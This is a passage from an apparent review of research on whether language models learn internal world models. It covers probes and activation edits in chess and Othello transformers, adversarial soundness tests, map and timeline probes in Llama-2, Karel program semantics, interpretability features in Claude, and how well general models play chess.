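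This notation let them test whether the model tracks the board without training a probe. They gave it a game followed by only the first half of the next move. After "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1", for example, the model has to predict where the piece on f1, a bishop with five legal destinations, will go. Predicting g1 would suggest that the model has lost track of what kind of piece it is, and predicting g2 would suggest that it has lost track of the pawn there.

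They tried this on 1,000 positions between 51 and 100 moves into a game, none of them reached by a sequence from the training games. These are the shares of predictions that were legal:

| Training games | Piece that the player really moved | Another piece that could move |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

The second task is harder because the model learned from moves people chose, and players often have no good reason to move the other piece.

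In a variant, the experimenters added the moving piece's letter to 15% of the moves during training, so that they could prompt the model with "N" for knight and see which square it predicted next. The best model predicted the square of a suitable piece 100% of the time when prompted with the kind of piece that actually moved next, and 99.6% of the time when prompted with other kinds. The letters gave this model some help that moves alone wouldn't.

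When Toshniwal and colleagues let the model look back only 50 tokens, the share of its predictions that were legal for the piece actually moved fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games, and from 97.7% to 95.8% with 200,000. The transformer seems to work out part of the position afresh from old moves, which a program that updated a board after every move wouldn't need to do.

### Othello-GPT and the board inside it

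Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but the record lists only the squares where players placed discs.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with about 25 million weights, to predict the next move in such records. The version researchers have studied most learned from games of random legal moves, and over 99% of its predictions were legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original work and what followed.

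Li's team trained a probe for each square to distinguish black, white and empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that probes with an extra nonlinear layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights. Li's team then used these nonlinear probes to edit the board represented in the model's activations, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

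A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that linear probes had failed because of their labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes were now right more than 99% of the time from about halfway through the network. The relation between the two sets of labels explains the change:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
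|---|---|---|
| black | me | black |
| black | you | white |
| white | me | white |
| white | you | black |

As with the two steps in the lamp texts, neither of the first two columns alone gives any information about the third. If the activations store the player's turn and the disc's owner as separate numbers, a nonlinear probe can combine them to recover the colour, but a linear probe can't because it can only add them up. Representing owners is also useful because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

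Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's internal board along these linear directions, and its predictions changed to match. So Othello-GPT's internal board passes both the probe test and the intervention test, at least for a model trained on random games. The same techniques gave poor results on a version trained on about 133,000 games between people.

### Board and player strength in a chess model

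In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the set of human Othello games was too small. Chess offered far more data. Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written in the usual "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" notation and read one character at a time. The smaller model had eight layers and 25 million weights, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million.

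The two models played legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, and won 46% and 64% of their games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Karvonen checked 100 of the games and found that by the tenth turn, each differed from every game in the training data, so the models weren't replaying stored games.

Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" identified the contents of 99.1% of squares in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger, compared with about 75% in networks with random weights. A score per square is a little flattering. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would get the whole board right only

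$$0.996^{64}\approx77\%$$

of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, in which case the true share is higher. The probes worked best at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, so the board is clearest some way before the output.

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen took 5,000 positions and found a piece the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. The probe gives a direction $p$ in the activations for "my pawn on c2". Karvonen removed the pawn by subtracting some multiple of this direction from the activation vector $x$:

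$$x'=x-\alpha p$$

The list of moves given to the model stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the model and checked them against both the real board and the board without the pawn. These are the results for the larger model:

| | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The edit did more than discourage moves from c2, the deleted pawn's square. That alone could have prevented most of the illegal moves at the top right, which were attempts to move the pawn, without changing any representation of the board. But at least 6.6% of the edited model's moves (92.0% minus 85.4% in the bottom row) were legal on the edited board and illegal on the real one, because they needed the pawn to be out of the way.

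After the edit, eight per cent of the moves were illegal even on the edited board, and the probe's readout of the other pawns became less distinct.

Human games also make it possible to test whether a model represents player strength, a latent variable that random games don't have. Karvonen trained probes on activations between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish players with an Elo chess rating below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, compared with 69.3% for a random network. It was most accurate at the last layer, so the estimate of strength may help select among moves the model has already computed.

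Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations. The larger model's win rate against Stockfish rose from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead cut the win rate to 11.9%, but that's weaker evidence, since almost any damage makes a model play worse.

The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7% of these games without an edit and 43.2% with the positive edit. Karvonen's explanation is that the model predicts the moves of weak players after such a bad start, but the edit may also work by making a strange game look more normal.

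### Similar features in seven models

Yuan and Søgaard asked whether different networks learn the same thing from Othello games. They trained seven models, from the small GPT-2 to versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion weights. After training on the full set of more than 20 million random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to about 3% to 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language usually didn't help, and often made the models worse at Othello.

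Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's final-layer vectors into another's for the same games. The average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models, the kind of games and the method. One method found its maps without any information about which vectors corresponded. They regard the result as strong evidence that the models had learned the Othello board.

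That conclusion goes too far. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games. After that many random games, 24% to 38% of the models' top predictions were still illegal, so they can't have shared an accurate representation of the board that they used reliably. All the models had also trained on the same moves, and the statistics of those moves could have given them similar vectors. A better test would compare the vectors for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

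### Many small rules and one board

Lin and colleagues examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT and reported in 2024 that the network had learned "a bag of heuristics", which at first seems to count against a world model. For example, one neuron in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

This is often correct, but the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owned the discs. If B4 already belonged to the opponent and C4 didn't, the move traps nothing in that direction and C4 should stay as it was. Other neurons presumably correct many of these mistakes.

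Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's legal-move accuracy stayed high when trees replaced the rule-like neurons, but fell sharply when those neurons were deleted.

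They also deleted only the neurons for one pattern that makes a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to support the same move.

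A model can represent the board in a form that researchers can read and still work through a collection of small rules. Research on Othello-GPT suggests that its first five layers mostly compute the board state and that the next two use it to find legal moves. Small rules can do both, since the neuron for A4 helps compute the board state and neurons in later layers use the result.

The rule for legal moves in Othello is a list of patterns. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of opposing discs ends at one of the player's own. A corner has three directions, each with possible lines of one to six opposing discs, which makes 18 patterns. The total for all 60 squares where players can move is 960, fewer than the number of neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT. A network that checked all 960 would follow the rule exactly. So the question is whether the learned list is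 complete and whether its entries all use the same representation of the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues found signs that Othello models rely less on the full board than the probes suggest. In their inductive bias probe, models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. After further training to reconstruct whole boards, a model could get discs wrong and still produce a board with the right legal moves. As in their world with five positions, next-token training had favoured the distinctions that affect which moves are legal next.

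### Searching for the move that breaks a model

A model that plays 99.8% legal moves may still fail often in positions that rarely come up. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) therefore tests chess models for soundness. A model is sound if the move it chooses is legal after any legal sequence of moves. Nobody can check every sequence, but a single illegal move shows that a model isn't sound.

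They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, on six sets of games. Three sets contained random legal games, and the others contained high-quality games, games by Stockfish, and the Lichess games that Karvonen had also used. On each set they trained four models:

- One predicted the next token in the usual way.
- One learned to spread its probability evenly over all the legal next tokens.
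- The other two had the same objectives, plus a linear probe that the experimenters trained together with the network to read the board.

To attack a model, a program plays White and always makes legal moves, while the model plays Black and always makes the move it rates most likely. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. The strongest attack looks one move ahead. Among its legal moves $w$, it picks the one that maximises

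$$\max_{a\ \text{illegal}}\;q(a\mid\text{game so far},\,w)$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the reply $a$. The other attackers chose the move that most confused a probe for the board, or the move the model considered least likely. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also tried random legal moves and the model's own favourite legal move.

Each attack played 1,000 games per model, starting from short openings taken from the training games. The attack in the last two columns is a version of the strongest one that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies:

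| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Success of random moves | Success of the attack | Success of the attack on models trained on all legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
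| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

*The second, third and fourth columns are for models trained on ordinary next-token prediction.*

None of the 24 models was sound. More data helped, but even the best models failed in a large share of games when an opponent looked for their weaknesses. Another 24 models with the LLaMA design showed the same pattern and were, if anything, easier to attack.

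The attacks' success rates include failures other than illegal moves. When the original form of the strongest attack played against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, 50% of the games ended because the model wrongly predicted that play was over, and 45% because it made an illegal move.

The high figures in the last column also partly reflect the length of the games. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models, especially those trained on all legal moves, became very unreliable beyond that point. Models trained to treat all legal moves as equally good are more likely to pass 150 moves because they don't play to end the game, while models that have learned to play like humans often finish well before then. This is still a failure of abstraction, because the rules for how a bishop can move don't depend on how many moves have been played.

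The models trained on Stockfish and Lichess games look much safer in the table, so Balogh and Jelasity checked whether this was only because the games stayed on familiar ground. They started the Lichess next-token model from random legal openings:

| Opening | Success of random moves | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 10.7% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
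| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The random openings were longer than the originals as well as stranger, and the extra length may explain some of the increase. But the result is consistent with the suspicion that a model which has learned to play sensible moves tends to bring the game back to positions like those in its training data. Its low error rate in those positions is weak evidence of how it handles other positions.

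### Do chess models use the boards that probes find?

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that, in most of their models, the board states decoded by probes had no causal role in choosing the next move. Karvonen's edits seem to show that board states do have a causal role in models trained on the same Lichess games.

If a model relied on the board that the probe reads, making that board wrong should cause illegal moves. An attack designed to do this increased the probe's errors, but it made the Lichess next-token model play an illegal move in only about 6% of games, fewer than an opponent playing random moves did. Only 19% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read, so in most failures the model played a move that this board ruled out.

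Training the probe together with the network didn't make the models noticeably sounder either, although with the larger training sets these probes got nearly every square right.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared two directions in the activations, one that would most improve the probe's reading of the board and one that would most improve the model's prediction. On average, these directions were almost at right angles. This is expected if they are unrelated, but it's weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. The average can also hide cases where the directions agree and others where they conflict.

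The researchers probably disagree because they looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, after which the model only has to turn its final vector into probabilities. Karvonen could read the board most clearly at layer 12 of 16 in the larger model, and the later layers of Othello-GPT use the board to find legal moves. A probe on the last layer may therefore be reading a leftover copy of the board that the model no longer uses.

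The studies also used different tests. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit activations, so they couldn't directly observe what happens when the board changes. Karvonen edited thousands of positions from ordinary play. A 92% success rate on those positions still leaves many failures, which are what an attacker searches for.

A model can also represent the board correctly but apply the rules badly. Many of the illegal moves involved a piece that couldn't move, for instance because the player first had to deal with a check. To avoid this mistake, a model needs the position of every piece and a rule that combines several positions. If it has the correct board but lacks some of the rules to apply to it, the probe will score well even though the model plays an illegal move. This would also explain why better probes didn't lead to sounder play.

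Researchers could test this explanation by editing the middle layers in positions where an attack succeeds. If correcting an error in the model's internal representation of the board stops it from predicting the illegal move, that error was the cause. If the representation was already correct, the fault was in the rules the model applies to it.

### Boards as training data

Models trained to predict the board directly also do worse in random games, so next-token prediction may not be the cause of these failures. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) gave networks the moves of up to 10 million Lichess games and trained them to predict the full position after every move. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the contents of all 64 squares and details such as castling rights.

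Four kinds of network, a transformer and three recurrent designs, each with roughly 40 million weights, predicted at least 99.95% of positions exactly in unseen human games. In random games of the same length, they predicted between 96.6% and 99.0%. Random games at their natural, longer length were harder still, and one network's accuracy fell from 98.7% in the shorter games to 61.2% in the longer ones. At smaller sizes, the recurrent networks did much better than the transformer.

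These networks were trained to predict the correct board at every step, and they still learned methods that worked better for human games than for chess in general. The choice of training games therefore explains part of the failure, whatever the training objective.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, shows that performance can depend strongly on the training positions, even when a model doesn't have to track the board. Tang trained versions of a small model, KinGPT, to choose the best move from a written description of the position. One version, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, gave legal moves in 98.5% of test puzzles. Another, trained on 54,681 positions from full games between versions of Stockfish, gave legal moves in only 28.3%. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of positions, but the first version also trained on about 244 times as many, so the amount of data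 could account for much of it.

A good score on chess puzzles is poor evidence of a broader understanding of the game. KinGPT has only 25 million weights and can only pick chess moves, yet a version trained on both sets found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles across 20 themes. The reported figure for a much larger language model with further training on chess was 53.6%.

### The three tests together

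The evidence supports different conclusions for different models:

| Model | Probe test | Intervention test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Over 99% accuracy with "mine" and "yours" | Edits change predictions as expected | No clear test, since the training games were already random |
| Karvonen's larger chess model | 99.6% of squares | 92% of moves fit the edited board | Win rate falls from 69.6% to 16.7% after 20 random moves; this measures strength as well as rules |
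| Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess next-token model | 97% of squares, about 92% if mostly empty ones don't count | No edits; the last-layer board seems to have little effect | The strongest attack succeeds in up to 86% of games |

The results in the first two columns are hard to explain if the models learned only which moves tend to follow which. Othello-GPT's training data contained neither a board nor the concept of disc ownership, and the chess models' moves changed when Karvonen removed a piece from their internal representation of the board but left the move record unchanged. In these cases, training on move prediction was enough to produce an internal state that represents a latent variable and affects the output.

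But an abstraction in the full sense also has to work outside familiar games, and the chess models fall short there. A model that is reliable only in familiar games is close to having what Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a local world model. Soundness is a very demanding standard, since a single error in a long game against a hostile opponent counts as failure, and many people playing without sight of the board would fail it too. The rise in errors after random openings is stronger evidence of the models' limits, because the Lichess model failed in almost half the games after 60 random moves, even though nobody was looking for its weaknesses.

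As in the earlier chess arithmetic, closing this gap would barely reduce the prediction loss. If the Lichess model gives illegal moves about 0.15% of its probability in ordinary games, in line with its share of illegal moves there, eliminating them would lower the loss by only about 0.002 bits per move. Training on games that reach stranger positions would make the same errors add more to the loss, which could help close the gap if the model had the capacity and data to learn the rules that handle those positions.

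## Concepts found inside models trained on ordinary text

The chess and Othello models were trained only on moves, so tracking the board was one of the few ways they could lower their loss. General language models train on text about many subjects, each a tiny part of the whole. Nobody can list all the latent variables behind that text, so researchers choose a property they can check against an outside record, such as a city's location, and look for it in the activations.

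The best evidence again comes from base models, which have had only pretraining.

### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world inside the base versions of Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They entered the names of 39,585 places one at a time, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted dates, such as the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. These are the $R^2$ scores on names that the researchers had held back:

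| Weights | Places worldwide | Places in New York City | Historical figures | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The smallest model placed well-known cities about as well as the largest. Increasing model size helped more with obscure places in New York and with headlines. The Llama-2 models also did much better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this difference to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

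A probe could score well at locating places even if the model represented only which country each place is in. It could learn one pair of coordinates per country and put every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other places that were closer to the target than the prediction was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model represents more than country labels.

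In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the main test with word2vec and similar static vectors, which don't change with context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an $R^2$ between 0.50 and 0.59 for places and between 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, all the probes ordered items poorly, although a real map or timeline should order them correctly.

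Barenholtz then used vectors trained on Wikipedia's links, with one vector for each article. These matched a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 on years of death. The comparison favors the static vectors, though, because someone has already matched each name to its article, whereas the Pythia model receives most names in several pieces and has to combine them. So the language model does compute which place or person a name refers to, which a table of word vectors can't do. After that, ordinary associations could supply most of what the probe reads.

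The same problem affects claims about inner states. Barenholtz cites a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues in which the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted which emotion a character in a story was feeling. The instructions for writing the stories forbade naming the emotion, to rule out a purely verbal explanation. But static vectors could also detect emotions in similar stories. Across twelve emotions, they ranked a story with the emotion above one without it about 85% of the time. Stories about grief share vocabulary even when they don't use the word "grief".

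Gurnee and Tegmark ran a small intervention, a kind of evidence that static vectors can't explain away. In the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, they found a single neuron whose activation followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron's activation at different values. This changed the predicted next token for all three works they tried. Three prompts are a small sample, but the model was a base model, and the results show that its output can depend on an internal state related to time.

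### Programs that a model writes

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer with 350 million weights from scratch on 500,000 texts, using only next-token prediction. Each text contained five starting grids, the five grids that resulted, and then a program of 6 to 10 commands that turned each starting grid into its result. The programs were in Karel, a teaching language whose commands turn a robot, move it around a grid, and make it pick up or put down markers. The texts never showed the grids produced partway through a program. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems.

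While the model wrote a program, probes used its activations to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. In the second half of the model's training, the probes' accuracy rose together with the share of correct programs. But the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, and a flexible probe could learn to work out the robot's state by running them.

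Jin and Rinard's control for this is clever. They kept the activations and the programs the same but changed what the commands meant, recomputed where the robot would be, and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations contained only a list of commands, learning to run it under the new meanings should be about as easy as before. These are the average accuracies for the three properties:

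| Probe | Real meanings | "Left" and "right" swapped | Commands given unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings were always easier to read, which suggests that the model had done some of the computation needed to run the program. The gap shrinks as the probes get more flexible, so the probe itself accounts for much of the 82.3% at the bottom. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison, because the robot's path is then a mirror image of the real one unless it meets an obstacle. But a probe could also compute the mirrored position quite easily from the real one, so we should expect a small gap even if the model tracks the robot well.

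They also used probes to try to read states the program had not reached yet. Two commands ahead, the most flexible probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing changes. One command ahead, it did worse than that assumption, at 79.2% against 83.9%. These results only weakly support the paper's suggestion that the model encodes what it intends to write.

Jin and Rinard didn't equip their model to interpret the examples, which Bender and Koller thought developers would have to do. But the model's training text was unusually helpful, because every program came with five correct examples of what the program does. The study also changed the meanings of commands but never the model's activations, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command.

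### Features that change the output

Probes find only the concepts researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limitation. It is a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers then look at what activates each feature.

The best-known example, discussed by Beckmann and Queloz, is a feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across many surface forms, including several languages, indirect descriptions and even pictures, and it reached its strongest activations only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its own physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but that level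 of activation is far outside normal use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature ordinarily does.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers went from single features to the connections between them. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they trained an approximate copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of sparse features, so that they could trace which features had led to a particular answer. They then checked the most interesting connections by changing features in the original model. Three of their cases bear on abstraction:

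- **Recall in two steps.** Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".
- **Rhymes.** Before starting the second line of a couplet, the model already had active features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit". Suppressing that feature led it to write a line with a different rhyme.
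- **Several languages.** Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, together with separate ones for the language of the answer.

The first case is hard to explain as a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin", because the edit acts on the model's representation of the state. The rhymes are evidence of planning, though Rofin and colleagues saw little sign of it in Gemma 2 2B. For both results, the researchers traced a copy of the model that doesn't reproduce it exactly and doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. They estimate that they got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

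*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) looked for the internal states that a model is ready to express in words. Its "Jacobian lens" is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages an activation's effect on later outputs over many contexts, which gives a list of the concepts that the activation tends to lead to (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places these states in a band of intermediate layers. In the chess models, the board was also clearest in the intermediate layers.

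*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares a set of Claude's internal states to thoughts that a person can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. It reports that once "France" is active in these states, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. That would be good evidence of abstraction, because one state serves several tasks. When the researchers blocked these states, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost much of its ability to reason. If this is right, much competent prediction doesn't depend on the states that look most like concepts.

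The lens picks out states that lead to words, so it will tend to miss abstractions that have no convenient word. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't limited to Claude. However, most of this evidence, like the bridge feature and the traced circuits, comes from a finished assistant rather than a base model.

### From word frequencies to context

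Researchers can follow pretraining by saving copies of a model along the way. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 saved copies in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. These included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, versions of GPT-2, and two kinds of network that aren't transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

One study compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting sequences of $n$ words. With $n=1$ this is how common a word is, and with $n=5$ it is how often the word follows the previous four. In every kind of model, predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then probabilities based on pairs of words, then those based on longer sequences. Larger models' predictions moved further away from the probabilities based on short sequences.

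They also fitted a regression with three ingredients:

$$\log q(w)\approx a\,\log p_1(w)+b\,\log p_5(w)+c\,\text{sim}(w)+k$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability for the word $w$, and $p_1$ and $p_5$ are its one-word and five-word n-gram probabilities. The term $\text{sim}(w)$ measures how similar the word's static vector is to the average vector of its context, and the regression fits the remaining coefficients. The formula fit best early in training, when it explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. That share then fell, most for the largest models, but it was never below 50% after the first few dozen training steps.

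A person who understood a text perfectly would also make predictions that correlate with these three quantities, because common words are common whatever method one uses to predict them. So the regression doesn't show that even a trained model is at least half word statistics. The test sentences were also all new to the models, so the models couldn't have stored the answers. The part that the formula fails to explain is more interesting, and it grows just as the larger models begin to do better on standard benchmarks.

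An experiment on attention gives more direct evidence about early training. Each attention step in a transformer has many parallel units called heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the average attention each head gives from one type of token to another, such as from "was" to "October". They then replaced the heads' actual attention with these averages. Early in the training of three Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, this made no difference to the loss, so the models were not yet gaining anything from adjusting attention to the particular text.

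The two began to diverge around the time the models learned induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the context. For example, if an unusual name occurs twice, a model can use what followed it the first time to predict what comes next. After the models learned induction, the averages became an increasingly poor substitute. Adler and colleagues show that context-specific computation appears later, but copying from earlier in a text falls well short of representing what the text is about.

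Neither study shows that models learn a hierarchy of concepts. Moving from pairs of words to sequences of five means using more context, but a longer sequence isn't more abstract. The results fit the theory of nested categories, which also predicts that local structure comes first, but a table of n-grams would show the same order. The Karel model comes closer to a test. It learned form before meaning, first writing varied programs that looked like its training data, with only about a quarter of them correct, and later getting over 90% correct. But Karel is a small artificial language. To test this for ordinary text, researchers would have to follow particular concepts through training and test when each starts to affect the output.

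### Do different models end up alike?

If models represent the world, models trained in different ways should represent it similarly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that representations are becoming more alike as models improve, even between text models and image models, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but adds that there is no consensus on what models converge to.

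*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Many measures give a positive score even to unrelated vectors, and this score grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

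To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that, for example, pictures no longer went with their captions, and recomputed the comparison many times. A similarity counts as real only if it scores higher than these shuffled comparisons. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall shape disappeared. Two models still tended to agree on which items are closest to a given one, but not on how close they are.

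*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies what counts as the same representation. If representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear map turns one into the other, two models can match almost automatically when their vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. If distances have to match exactly, models of different kinds generally can't match.

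Shared neighbours are still some evidence that both models reflect regularities in the world. Skis appear near snow in photographs and in sentences because people ski on snow. But a table of co-occurrences would also put skis near snow, so convergence is weak evidence that either model has learned more than co-occurrences.

### Chess in general language models

In 2023, chess players noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting, played well when given a game record to complete. Mathieu Acher tested it in hundreds of games for a blog post, *Debunking the Chessboard*, and estimated its strength at about 1,750 Elo, the level of a good club player, but about 16% of its games contained an illegal move. The chat version of GPT-3.5 was much less reliable, and so was GPT-4, although GPT-4 was stronger in most other ways.

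Training data could explain GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's strength, but not why GPT-4 did worse. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published later that year, mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included games between players rated 1,800 or higher. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar games, its strength isn't very surprising, since Karvonen's models learned to play from game records with a tiny fraction as many weights.

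The other explanation is that chat training damaged the ability or made it harder to elicit. A conversation about the next move looks quite different from the game records in the training data. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight found that GPT-4o played much better when it had to repeat the whole game before giving its move, which fits the idea that the ability was present but hard to elicit. Nobody outside OpenAI can properly distinguish between these explanations, because the company has published neither the base models nor their training data.

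More recent models vary enormously. *Game Arena* (2026) had models from five companies play each other, using the best versions available in February 2026. On its own internal scale, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1,325, GPT-5.2 scored 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 236. A difference of $d$ Elo points means that the stronger player should take this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For Gemini against Claude, that is more than 99%. The two models performed similarly on most other tasks, so a good general model isn't necessarily good at chess.

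*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) rates models against chess programs on the scale of the website Lichess. Queen, a language model the researchers trained for chess in seven rounds, reached 2,697. Its expected win rate was 97.4% against OpenAI's Sol and 94.6% against Google's Gemini, both using a lot of written reasoning. By the formula above, Sol's rating would be about 2,070 and Gemini's about 2,200. These figures are rough because each model played only 32 games, but they are strong for general models and well above what critics in 2023 would have expected.

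In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model tracks the position in a chess game, separately from how well it plays, using only its output. They gave GPT-4o the first 5 to 50 moves of each of 10,000 Lichess games and asked it to write the resulting position in standard notation. They then picked random sequences of four moves that were legal on the model's board and checked whether those sequences were also legal on the real one. Counting correct squares would be misleading, because a board missing only a king scores over 98% but makes no sense as a chess position.

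About 60% of these sequences were legal for the shortest games, but only about 1.5% were for the longest. Harang and colleagues also report that the chance of a legal next move stayed near one, which is hard to reconcile with so few legal four-move sequences. *ChessQA* (2025) reports similar failures over long games on another benchmark that asks models to convert moves into positions.

A model that writes down the wrong board might still track the right one internally. The notation is awkward, with digits standing for runs of empty squares, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request. The test measures whether GPT-4o, which isn't a base model, can report the position. This is weaker evidence than the probes and edits provide for Karvonen's chess models.

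### What later training changes

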